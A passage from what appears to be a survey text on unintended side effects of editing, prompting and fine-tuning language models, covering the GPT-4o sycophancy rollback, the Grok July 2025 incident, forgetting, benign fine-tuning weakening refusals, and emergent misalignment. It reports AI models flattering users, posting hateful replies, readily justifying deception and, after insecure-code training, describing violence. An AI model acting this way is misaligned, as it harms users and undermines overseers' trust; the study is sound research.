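All these tests cover only behaviors that somebody thought to test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where nobody did. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

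OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the evaluation and trial results.

OpenAI writes that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, so people had this invariant in mind but nobody measured it. For detecting sycophancy, the trial with users may have been worse than no test at all. People tend to like being agreed with, so a collateral change toward flattery can raise the score that is supposed to reveal problems. The testers who noticed something were reading answers without a fixed question in mind, which is slow and hard to turn into a number.

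### Searching for changes nobody listed

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated that kind of reading. (Another approach is to fix a long list of behaviors and record how a change to each affects all the others, which gives a cross-effect matrix, but somebody still has to write the list.) Their pipeline compares an original model with an altered one in four steps:

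1. Sort a large bank of prompts into groups of similar ones, and have both models answer them in free text under the same settings.
2. For each group, show a language model a sample of answers from both, typically 20 pairs, and ask it to describe in plain language how they differ.
3. Give another language model this description and an answer it hasn't seen, without revealing which model wrote it. Have it score from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the original model.
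4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

The last two steps are essential because a language model asked for a difference will nearly always give one. The correction aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the descriptions that pass. The separation score is the chance that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random answer from the altered one, and it works like the score Sheng and Lu used for flips.

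To test whether the pipeline detects real changes, the researchers planted 36 personas, one at a time, by instructing a Gemini model to answer as, for example, a believer in Hinduism or somebody interested in acquiring power. For each persona, they searched for changes using prompts about the other 35. When asked about same-sex attraction, the original model cited current science, while the version with the Hindu persona talked about the Vedas and dharma. The pipeline described the altered model as answering "through a Hindu-dharma lens".

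It recovered all 36 planted personas in all four runs. This was a lenient test, since a run counted as a recovery if just one of as many as 35 descriptions matched. The share of prompt groups that led to a match is more informative, and it averaged 65%. For opposition to LGBTQ rights it was only 10%, probably because the model was reluctant to adopt that persona. A persona written into every prompt is also a broad change, which makes it much easier to find than most side effects.

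### Ten edits and a drift toward Albania

Pope and colleagues next used ROME to make ten ordinary ZsRE edits, one after another, to a Llama model with 8 billion weights. One edit gave Tirana as the city where Abel Seyler was living when he died, and another changed the year a missile entered service.

The edits worked by the usual measures, raising accuracy on the edited facts from 36% to 98%. Accuracy on neighboring facts averaged 80% afterward, which suggests that the edits also changed something else but doesn't show what. Pope and colleagues also ran a standard personality test, which measures only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" when the model is asked whether it would agree with various statements. The results hardly changed.

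The free text had changed a good deal. The edited model often wrote about politics or human rights in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, regardless of the prompt. It often described people as political figures where the original model had described them as entertainers. Its answers also tended to read like entries on an assessment form, and it justified harm or deception more readily. These descriptions of the changes come from different prompt banks, and 30% to 85% of the candidate descriptions passed the blind test, depending on the bank.

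Pope and colleagues connect the political drift with edits like the one about Tirana, and suspect that the assessment style comes from the edits' question format. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test either one, for instance by rerunning the search without the Tirana edit. The contrast between the two kinds of test doesn't depend on any explanation.

As with the models trained on insecure code, nobody would have listed this change in advance. Once the search has found it, an engineer can add "does not bring up Albania" as an invariant and test it cheaply on every later version. Pope and colleagues put the cost of generating and checking a description at about nine cents, so developers can afford to run a search like this before a release.

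### The judge, the prompts and rare cases

A description that passes the blind test is useful for telling the models apart, but some of its claims may still be false. Descriptions often list several differences, and a single strong clue can be enough to pass. If the judge can recognize the edited model from its references to Albania, the description will pass whether or not its claim about ethics is true.

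The number of findings also depends on the judge. With their usual judge, a Qwen model, Pope and colleagues accepted an average of 29.3 descriptions per prompt bank in the editing case. The average was 14.0 with a Gemini model and 16.7 with GPT-5 nano. The ranking of the interventions is more trustworthy than these counts because it was the same with all three judges. With each one, the measured change from the edits was smaller than the change from training on another model's reasoning and larger than the change from an attempt to remove the model's knowledge of Harry Potter.

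In the Harry Potter case, the results depended heavily on the prompts. Pope and colleagues ran 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, and none of the resulting descriptions passed. When the prompts asked the model to finish a sentence about a person or thing, about 10 of 50 descriptions passed. The altered model more often left blanks or made false statements about people unrelated to Harry Potter. The effect was mild, but an engineer using only the personality prompts would have reported no side effects. It is hard to predict which prompts will reveal a change. Opposition to LGBTQ rights was the hardest persona to detect, yet prompts about it were among the best at exposing the other personas.

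Changes that appear only in rare contexts are the hardest to catch, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose the judge recognizes every affected answer and all other answers look alike. If a share p of the altered model's answers is affected, the separation score is

0.5 + p/2.

In the editing case, the weakest descriptions that passed scored about 0.58. Even with this ideal judge, a change would have to affect roughly one answer in six within its group of prompts to score that high. The method would miss a model that gives dangerous advice once in a thousand conversations. A larger sample helps, and the number of clean tests can be used to calculate an upper limit on the rate of missed failures, but only for inputs like those in the sample.

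Some contexts are missing from the sample. Pope and colleagues used single prompts and cut answers off at 112 tokens, so their search could not have found a change that develops over a long conversation or in the middle of a programming task. It would also have missed a concise assistant that drops a safety warning only at the end of a long answer.

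## Prompting and constraints stated in words

Someone prompting a model can write down what should stay the same. For example, an operator who wants a concise assistant can add "keep every safety warning" to the instruction about length. However, nothing in the model forces its output to comply.

### With the prompt and without it

A model gives answer y to input x with probability p(y | x). Adding a prompt s changes this to p(y | s, x) but leaves the weights unchanged. In a new conversation, deleting s therefore restores the original probabilities exactly for every input, and no testing is needed to confirm this. If an operator deletes "be concise" halfway through a conversation, the model's earlier short answers remain part of its input, and the model may well continue in the same style.

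While the prompt is in place, it doesn't guarantee that the model's behavior will stay the same on any input. Attention lets every later position draw on the prompt's tokens, so an instruction about length is also part of the computation that produces a medical answer or a line of code. Limiting the instruction to certain topics doesn't change this, because the limit is also text in the prompt.

A new rule can also make other rules impossible to follow, even if it doesn't refer to them. In one example from *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026), GPT-5-mini received eight instructions at once, one of which asked for the answer in JSON, a strict data format. The model returned JSON, so its answer lacked the closing "Summary:" line, section heading, short title and all-lowercase text that four of the other instructions asked for. No error message appeared, so an operator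 who adds a JSON rule to a prompt that already works could lose four behaviors this way and not notice.

### "Be concise, and change nothing else"

Suppose a user asks the assistant how to remove mold from bathroom tiles. The original answer lists five steps, explains why mold comes back, and warns against mixing bleach with other cleaning products. With "Be concise" in the prompt, the model has to leave something out, but the instruction doesn't specify what. The operator would be glad to lose the explanation but not the warning, and the model may drop either.

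Now the operator adds "Change nothing else." Taken literally, this conflicts with the first sentence, because a much shorter answer has to omit some content. A more sensible reading is that everything important should stay, but that depends on what the operator considers important, which the operator hoped not to have to write down. An answer without the explanation and an answer without the warning could both count as changing only the length, and a tester couldn't mark either one wrong, because the clause doesn't specify which kinds of questions or which properties of the answer must stay the same.

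| Sentence in the prompt | What a tester can check |
|---|---|
| Be concise | The number of words |
| Change nothing else | Nothing, until somebody names a property |
| Keep warnings about physical danger | Whether the warning appears, on questions that call for one |
| Code must still run | Whether the code runs |

The "nothing else" clause also relies on a comparison with the answer the model would have given without the prompt, which it normally never writes. The model could write the long version first and then shorten it, but that would use the time and tokens the operator may have wanted to save.

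A clause of this kind does help when the prompt includes the original. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible fix for each, and asked models to repair them. They measured unnecessary editing as the share of tokens the model changed minus the share that the smallest fix changes. For a function of 100 tokens with a one-token bug, a repair that changes 20 tokens scores 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19.

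Unnecessary editing averaged 0.195 over 50 model settings. When the request also told the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average fell by about a third, to 0.131, and the share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues could measure this because they had two texts to compare token by token. The concise assistant's wording is supposed to change, so a similar comparison would mostly count wanted changes.

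### What brevity prompts change

The side effects of a brevity prompt depend on the questions the model is asked. In *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025), the prompt "Please write as concisely as possible" raised the average conciseness score from 44.8 to 57.2 out of 100 and lowered correctness by only 1.7 percentage points.

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, found larger losses on questions that invite misinformation. Some questions came from satirical websites and assumed a false story was true, so a good answer had to correct the premise. Instructions such as "Answer the question briefly" significantly weakened resistance to misinformation in 11 of 17 models, by up to 20%, probably because correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it.

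Brevity can also help. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that large models' accuracy rose by 26 points when they were limited to 50 words on mathematics problems and 10 on reading comprehension. But Hakim had selected the 115 problems, out of 1,485, on which large models did worse than small ones, so the gain is weak evidence about ordinary questions. An operator who tested a brevity prompt only on problems like these would see an improvement and could miss that the prompt also weakens resistance to false premises.

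A deployed model can follow countable rules more closely than rules about manner. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) compared 17,930 conversation turns from two studies of a GPT-4o career adviser with the adviser's prompts. The second study's prompt limited replies to two sentences, and 72% of replies complied. It also told the adviser not to be "overly agreeable", but 52% of replies contained praise or reassurance. The same prompt asked for "gently challenging" questions, but only 1.2% of replies challenged the user, compared with 1.1% in the first study, whose prompt didn't ask for such questions. Nepal and colleagues recommend replacing rules about manner with countable ones, such as at most one affirming clause per reply, so that violations will be noticed. They don't promise that models will follow the new rules better.

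The second prompt may also have had a side effect. The number of times the adviser asked each participant to settle on a choice rose from 4.8 to 10.1, which Nepal and colleagues link partly to the shorter, faster exchanges. In the second study, people who received more of these requests ended up with more doubts about their career plans. The prompt may not be the cause, because the two studies had different participants and hesitant people attract more such requests. Still, few people testing a length limit would think to count how often the model presses people to decide.

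### Leaving requirements out and putting them in

If "change nothing else" is too vague, a prompt can list what should stay. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of omitting a requirement from a prompt and of stating many at once. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt in the main experiment stated 10 of the 20, so every requirement was present in some prompts and missing from others. They used scripts and language models to judge the outputs, and the language models' judgments agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time.

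Leaving a requirement out lowered compliance with it by 22.6% on average, but in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did so most often for format requirements (70.7% of cases), such as starting with a summary, and much less often for conditional ones (22.9%), such as warning travelers about the weather. The safety warning in the mold example is also conditional, since it belongs in only some answers.

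Compliance with unstated requirements was also less stable across model versions. When a newer version replaced an older one, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one update of GPT-4o, for example, outputs were 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Operators may not have known that such behavior was at risk.

Stating every requirement in the prompt causes a different problem, because models then follow each one less reliably on average. The models followed a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements stated together, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but compliance with others fell for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3%.

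The models in that study date mostly from 2024. Newer models still lose track of long lists, as several tests from 2026 show:

- Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 constraints that a program can check, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. The best model, GPT-5.5, met all of them in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three or fewer.
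- Anand and Chattaraj found that three models followed about 96% of instructions when they received one at a time, but only 20% to 60% when they received twenty. They combined instructions at random, so some combinations were impossible to satisfy.
- Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, went up to 160 rules. By 80 rules, none of the five models, which included Claude Sonnet 5, gave a single answer that followed all of them.

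Vasileva found that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, so the chances of success multiply. If a model follows each of 20 rules 95% of the time, it follows all 20 in only

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of its answers. The constraints in these tests are more artificial than most that an operator would write, and counting only perfect answers is a harsh standard. The GPT-6 models, which none of the tests includes, may do better. But for the models tested, each additional invariant in a prompt tends to make the others a little less reliable.

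One compromise is to state only the requirements the model wouldn't meet by default. When Yang and colleagues had a program search for the best selection of requirements, average compliance rose by 3.8% and the prompts became 41% to 45% shorter. The operator still has to test the omitted requirements, because they depend on default behavior that the next update may change.

### Same score, different judgments

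A prompt can also change how a model judges without changing how often it is right. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One prompt was neutral, and another drew attention to contradictions. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the shares of correct answers were:

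| Prompt | All pairs | Second sentence follows | Contradicts | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 85.8% | 87.4% | 80.7% | 89.2% |
| Contradiction | 86.4% | 77.8% | 97.0% | 84.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the model now caught nearly every contradiction and more often failed to recognize when one sentence follows from another. The share of all pairs it labeled contradictory rose by 8 percentage points. An invariant on the average score would hold, but the model would be less reliable for a reviewer who uses it to confirm that a summary follows from a report. This is the study's clearest example of a change that does not show up in the average score. A prompt that emphasized uncertainty lowered the same model's overall accuracy to 75.4%, which an ordinary test would have detected.

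### Putting the new fact in the prompt

In-context knowledge editing places a new fact, such as "Bob works at Google", before every question. The weights still favor the old answer, UPS, so the new sentence has to override them each time.

Stating a new fact in the prompt generally handles the fact's consequences better than weight editing does, as in the RippleEdits tests and Slocum and colleagues' experiments with false facts. The model can probably combine the new sentence with its other knowledge as it would with any text, so if the prompt gives Bob a new employer, nobody has to list his new coworkers separately. However, the old answer is still in the weights, so the model might return to it if a user insists that Bob works at UPS, as often happened with Slocum and colleagues' prompts.

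An in-context edit has perfect locality on questions asked without the edited statement in the prompt, but its locality on other questions is uncertain. Those questions all follow the edited statement, a condition that one benchmark described earlier uses to make its locality questions harder.

*Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) tests a simplified version of the problem, in which a model has to copy a text of random words while replacing certain words with others. Kutomanov calls it a misfire when a replacement word appears where no rule applies. Dipankar Sarkar found, and Kutomanov confirmed, that GPT-4o mini wrongly replaced other words more often than it missed a required replacement, and more than 20 times as often when the prompt contained a single rule. In 66% of the answers with wrong replacements, every required replacement was correct, so a test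 of the target change alone would have passed them. The equivalent for Bob would be a model that gives his new employer correctly and then says that Alice works at Google too. These rates don't carry over to ordinary questions, because the model is small and the texts are meaningless, but misfires can occur even with only one rule in the prompt.

An operator can keep the answers to most questions unchanged by adding the sentence only when a search finds it relevant. All other questions reach the original model with nothing added. But the search now determines which questions the edit affects, and a search for Bob's name will miss "Who works at UPS?"

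### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted replies that its team later called "horrific behavior". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the team's explanation that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 unexpectedly restored outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours.

Willison (2025) reproduces the part of the account that names the responsible lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its response, and a third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. None of them mentions hatred or extremism, but according to the account, they led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases to make a reply engaging. They also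 made it reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The instruction to follow the user's tone was especially harmful because it led Grok to go along with unsavory posts when it should have refused, though the same line would probably have been harmless in a friendly thread.

The account comes from xAI, the company responsible, so it deserves some caution. Nobody there had deliberately chosen these lines for that day, so the incident shows how much a few sentences can change a model's behavior, but not whether careful testing would have caught the problem.

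The Grok team found the lines by ablation, which means removing parts of a prompt and observing what changes. Anthropic found the harm from its brevity line the same way, and has since committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. But harm may come from two lines together, as it did in Anthropic's case, and removing one line at a time can miss it. A prompt with 30 lines contains 435 pairs, and few teams will test them all. Existing tools don't help much. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) listed 50 things that developers need to know when they change a prompt, including 16 that none of 72 tools addressed.

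### Do stronger models know what to keep?

People leave most of what they expect from each other unsaid, and a good enough model might likewise infer which behavior an operator wants to keep. Some evidence supports this. In Yang and colleagues' study, o3-mini, a reasoning model, guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, somewhat more than the average. In the code repairs, Claude Opus 4.7 made small changes even without an instruction to preserve anything, and adding the instruction made little difference.

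But models that are better at a task don't reliably make smaller unnecessary edits. With a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 repaired 82.3% of the functions, yet its unnecessary edits were more than four times as large as those of Opus 4.7. Reasoning reduced such edits in some models and increased them in others. In one family of open models, they grew from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

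Anthropic's brevity instruction let final answers run longer when the task required it, but performance still fell. The exception didn't cover text between actions, so the loss may have come from that text, where the model had no discretion.

As models get better at inferring what should stay unchanged, operators will probably have to state fewer invariants, especially those that nearly everyone shares. Operators will still have to state the ones specific to them. A model may correctly infer that it should keep warnings about bleach, for example, but not that a shop's lawyers require a particular sentence about refunds.

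## Fine-tuning, forgetting and distance from the original model

Deleting a prompt restores the model's earlier behavior, but fine-tuning changes its weights, and the usual training objective includes nothing to preserve that behavior.

### An objective with one term

In supervised fine-tuning, an engineer supplies inputs x with wanted outputs y and adjusts the weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = − average of log p(y | x, θ),

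where the average runs over the new examples. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) writes out this objective for a common case, in which somebody adapts a chat model to a harmless task with data that include no harmful requests and no refusals. Any change to the weights that lowers the loss then counts as progress, whether or not the model still refuses to help build a bomb.

In the two-weight network, training on Bob raises only the first weight, to 3, which shifts Alice's output. If the engineer then trains on Alice alone until her output is 2 again, this partly undoes the edit to Bob. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, and Alice's inputs are (0.6, 0.8), so both weights move, to 2.64 and 0.52, and Bob's output falls from 3 to 2.64.

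In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in networks that learned one task after another. They called it catastrophic interference, but most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

Fine-tuning makes language models forget some skills more than others. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on new documents, such as 5,000 invented news stories. Scores for following instructions, mathematics and code often fell sharply, while scores on four other benchmarks mostly changed little. Models gain those three skills mainly in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. The more a skill had improved in post-training, the more of it fine-tuning removed, with correlations of 0.83 to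 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth. Each correlation rests on only seven benchmarks, but the pattern suggests that fine-tuning pushes a model back toward its state before post-training. One model improved on a set of reasoning tasks where its pretrained version had scored higher than its post-trained version.

If engineers writing invariants can compare an assistant with its pretrained version, they get a rough list of the skills most at risk.

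### Holding examples, weights or outputs fixed

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. Replaying Alice's question while training on Bob's gives the earlier solution with weights of 3 and 0.25, which spoils Carla's output because nobody replayed her question. Replay protects the behavior in the replayed examples and any other behavior that depends on the weights in the same way.

Elastic weight consolidation holds weights in place instead of examples. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced it and compares it to a spring that ties the weights to their old values. For a network that has learned task A and is now learning task B, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) gives the objective as

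L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²,

where L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets the strength of all the springs together. Fᵢ is the stiffness of one spring. If every spring were equally stiff, the network would remember task A but fail to learn task B, so the method makes a spring stiff only where task A depends on the weight.

It measures that dependence with Fisher information. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines the version that this method uses as

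Fᵢ = average of ( ∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ )²,

where the average runs over data from the old task. The derivative shows how strongly the log-probability of an answer responds to a small change in weight i. Squaring it stops positive and negative responses from canceling out. A weight with a value near zero can move a long way at almost no cost to the old task, at least while the network stays close to its old weights.

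For Alice's question, the Fisher values of the two weights are 0.36 and 0.64, the squares of her inputs (if we treat the output as the mean of a bell curve with a variance of one). When the engineer trains on Bob, the springs hold back the first weight and leave the second at 1. Training never reaches the solution in which the second weight falls to 0.25 and cancels the first weight's effect on Alice, because a separate spring for each weight can't represent two changes that cancel. The full Fisher matrix can, because it has an entry for every pair of weights, but a model with 1.5 billion weights has more than a quintillion pairs.

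A KL penalty keeps a model's output probabilities close to the original's without directly restricting its weights. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that ordinary LoRA training caused severe forgetting in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Adding a KL penalty and replaying text similar to the original training data almost eliminated the forgetting and made the models only slightly worse at learning the new task.

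Padmanabhan and colleagues had less success with a KL penalty and no replay. The table shows scores in percent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct after training on the invented news:

| Training | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| With a KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| With LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
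| With smaller training steps | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| DiSC | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

The penalty preserved little of the model's mathematical ability. LoRA preserved most of it but taught the model fewer new facts. Taking smaller update steps, which requires no special method, had the same two effects.

DiSC, the researchers' own method, takes its target outputs from the original model. A frozen copy of that model is given the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. The copy in training has to match those predictions without being given the beginning, so it has to learn the information the beginning contained. For example, a story might begin with Bob leaving UPS for Google and continue with his first day at the new office. The frozen copy, given the beginning, predicts a sentence about Google, and the copy in training learns to do the same. The method still has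 only one term, but that term now trains the model to match what the original would have predicted if given the news.

### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs. The model writes several answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and calling software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on success, and they used no KL penalty.

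A method that learns less will usually forget less, so a fair comparison has to match methods at the same level of new skill. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed as skill on the new task rose. Supervised training reached similar skill but lost old abilities, most severely in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses.

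Their explanation is that many different models can solve the same task, and reinforcement learning tends to end at one close to the original. Suppose a model sees a handwritten 4 and gives probabilities of 0.6 to "4", 0.2 to "0" and 0.2 to "7". The new task is to name any digit that is even or odd like the one in the picture, so "4" and "0" are both right. Reinforcement learning removes the wrong answer and tends to keep the right ones in proportion, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence of the new distribution Q from the original P is then

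D(Q‖P) = ln(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.22 nats.

A supervised data set might instead label every even digit "0". A model that learns this perfectly is also always right, but its divergence is ln(1 / 0.2), or about 1.61 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among distributions that are always right, the one that keeps the proportions has the smallest divergence from the original. They also prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest solution, under assumptions that neural networks meet only approximately.

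To test the explanation, they used this digit task on a small network that had also learned to recognize clothing. They trained about 500 versions with each method on the digits alone and measured how much worse each became at recognizing clothing. A curve based only on the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). It fit supervised and reinforcement learning equally well. In the language models, the R² was 0.71.

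Other measures did worse on the digit task. The distance the weights moved gave an R² between 0.34 and 0.58, even when the researchers scaled each weight's change by its Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation does. Changes in activations gave an R² between 0.52 and 0.55.

The most persuasive result comes from a supervised run with ideal labels. For each picture, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which distribution over correct answers was closest to the original network's, and drew the labels from it. This run forgot less than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning isn't essential for limiting forgetting. But they could do the calculation only because the digit task has ten possible answers. It can't be done for a language model solving a mathematics problem, because nobody can list all the correct solutions.

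### Retaining by Doing and later tests

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) confirms that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. The study trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. On the puzzles, supervised training improved Llama 3.1 8B by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning improved it by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain the advantage.

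They attribute the reduced forgetting to fresh data from the model itself. Training on correct answers that the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote a new batch of answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training caused little or no forgetting.

Chen and colleagues are less convinced that distance from the original model explains forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, supervised training on general knowledge produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points on other tasks, while reinforcement learning on puzzles produced a divergence of 34.9 and a loss of only 0.9 points. Differences in answer length may explain part of the gap in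 divergence, since divergence adds up over the length of a text.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found an even weaker link when they trained on documents. The correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.54 depending on the model, the documents and the skill, so in some cases the models that had moved further forgot less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that divergence in outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting. In its experiments, reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits than supervised training did, but learned the new task more slowly.

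One reason for the disagreement may be which questions the divergence covers. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) states a bound for a small training update:

forgetting on an old task ≤ C · (average KL divergence on that task's prompts) + a small remainder,

where C depends on how smooth the loss is. The bound concerns prompts from the old task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task because the old tasks of a language model are too many to list, and nothing in the bound says that this substitute must work. It works if a model that moves far on chemistry questions also moves far on everything else. That seems to hold for their digits and fairly well for their language models, but not for Padmanabhan and colleagues' news stories.

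The methods also have different objectives. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that in one theoretical comparison, the objective resembling supervised training fits only new data, while the one resembling reinforcement learning fits a mixture that includes old behavior. Part of reinforcement learning's advantage may therefore come from including the old behavior in the objective, rather than from a better way of learning the new behavior.

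Even a perfect correlation between average distance and average forgetting would not protect a particular behavior. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is a harmful request. The original model refuses such requests 99% of the time, and the altered one 10% of the time. Counting only whether the model refuses, the divergence on a harmful request is

0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.10) + 0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.90) ≈ 2.2 nats.

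If nothing else changes, the average divergence over all prompts is about 0.002 nats, so the model would stay well under a limit of 0.02. And if the engineer measures divergence only on the new task, the average doesn't include harmful requests.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

In practice, fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained several models to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics problems. The models' safety scores fell as they moved away from their starting points. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning speech-processing models on harmless recordings raised the share of successful attacks from single digits to as much as 87%. The 87% figure is a worst case, since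 the researchers had filtered the recordings by their proximity to harmful ones.

A model's activations may still differ between harmful and harmless requests after it stops refusing the harmful ones. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights. Where refusals weakened, a linear classifier could still separate harmful from harmless requests using the activations. An engineer who checked only the activations would miss the weakened refusals, so a requirement that refusals stay the same has to be tested on the model's responses.

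Larger models may forget less, but the evidence is mixed. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that their larger models lost less safety. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same trade-off between learning and forgetting at 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. In the LoRA experiments with replay, larger models seemed to forget more when nothing was done to prevent it.

### Emergent misalignment

Weaker refusals make a model more willing to do harm only when someone asks. But models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code expressed a wish to harm people in reply to innocent questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Control copies fine-tuned on secure code didn't behave this way, so the effect depended on the code being insecure, not just on further training.

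The 20% rate of misaligned answers for GPT-4o comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. That is still far too high for an assistant, but the difference shows how much the rate depends on the questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 240 unfinished sentences in place of the eight questions. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so in both of their training runs, and each has more than 200 billion weights.

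Other training data can have stronger effects, so size is not the only factor. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Misalignment also tended to appear late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during 40 steps of training and looked for the last copy that was not measurably more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In seven runs that led to misalignment, these copies had already learned 93% of the target skill on average. An engineer who stops training once the model has learned the task can therefore avoid much of the problem, even without considering misalignment. This doesn't always work, since in one run the last such copy had learned only 75% of the skill.

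Other researchers doubt that the effect is as solid as it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, but this turned out to depend largely on response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) presents evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual score mixes misalignment with a general loss of ability. These findings are good reasons to distrust any single percentage, but they don't explain away the difference between models trained on secure and insecure code, which Schreiber and Goldstein found again in GPT-4o with six separate tests.

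Several remedies hold something fixed during the training itself:

- *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that a KL penalty removed about 95% of the misalignment. But it also stopped the model from learning the harder levels of a task whose rules differed greatly from what the model expected. The study recommends mixing in carefully selected safety examples, which is a form of replay.
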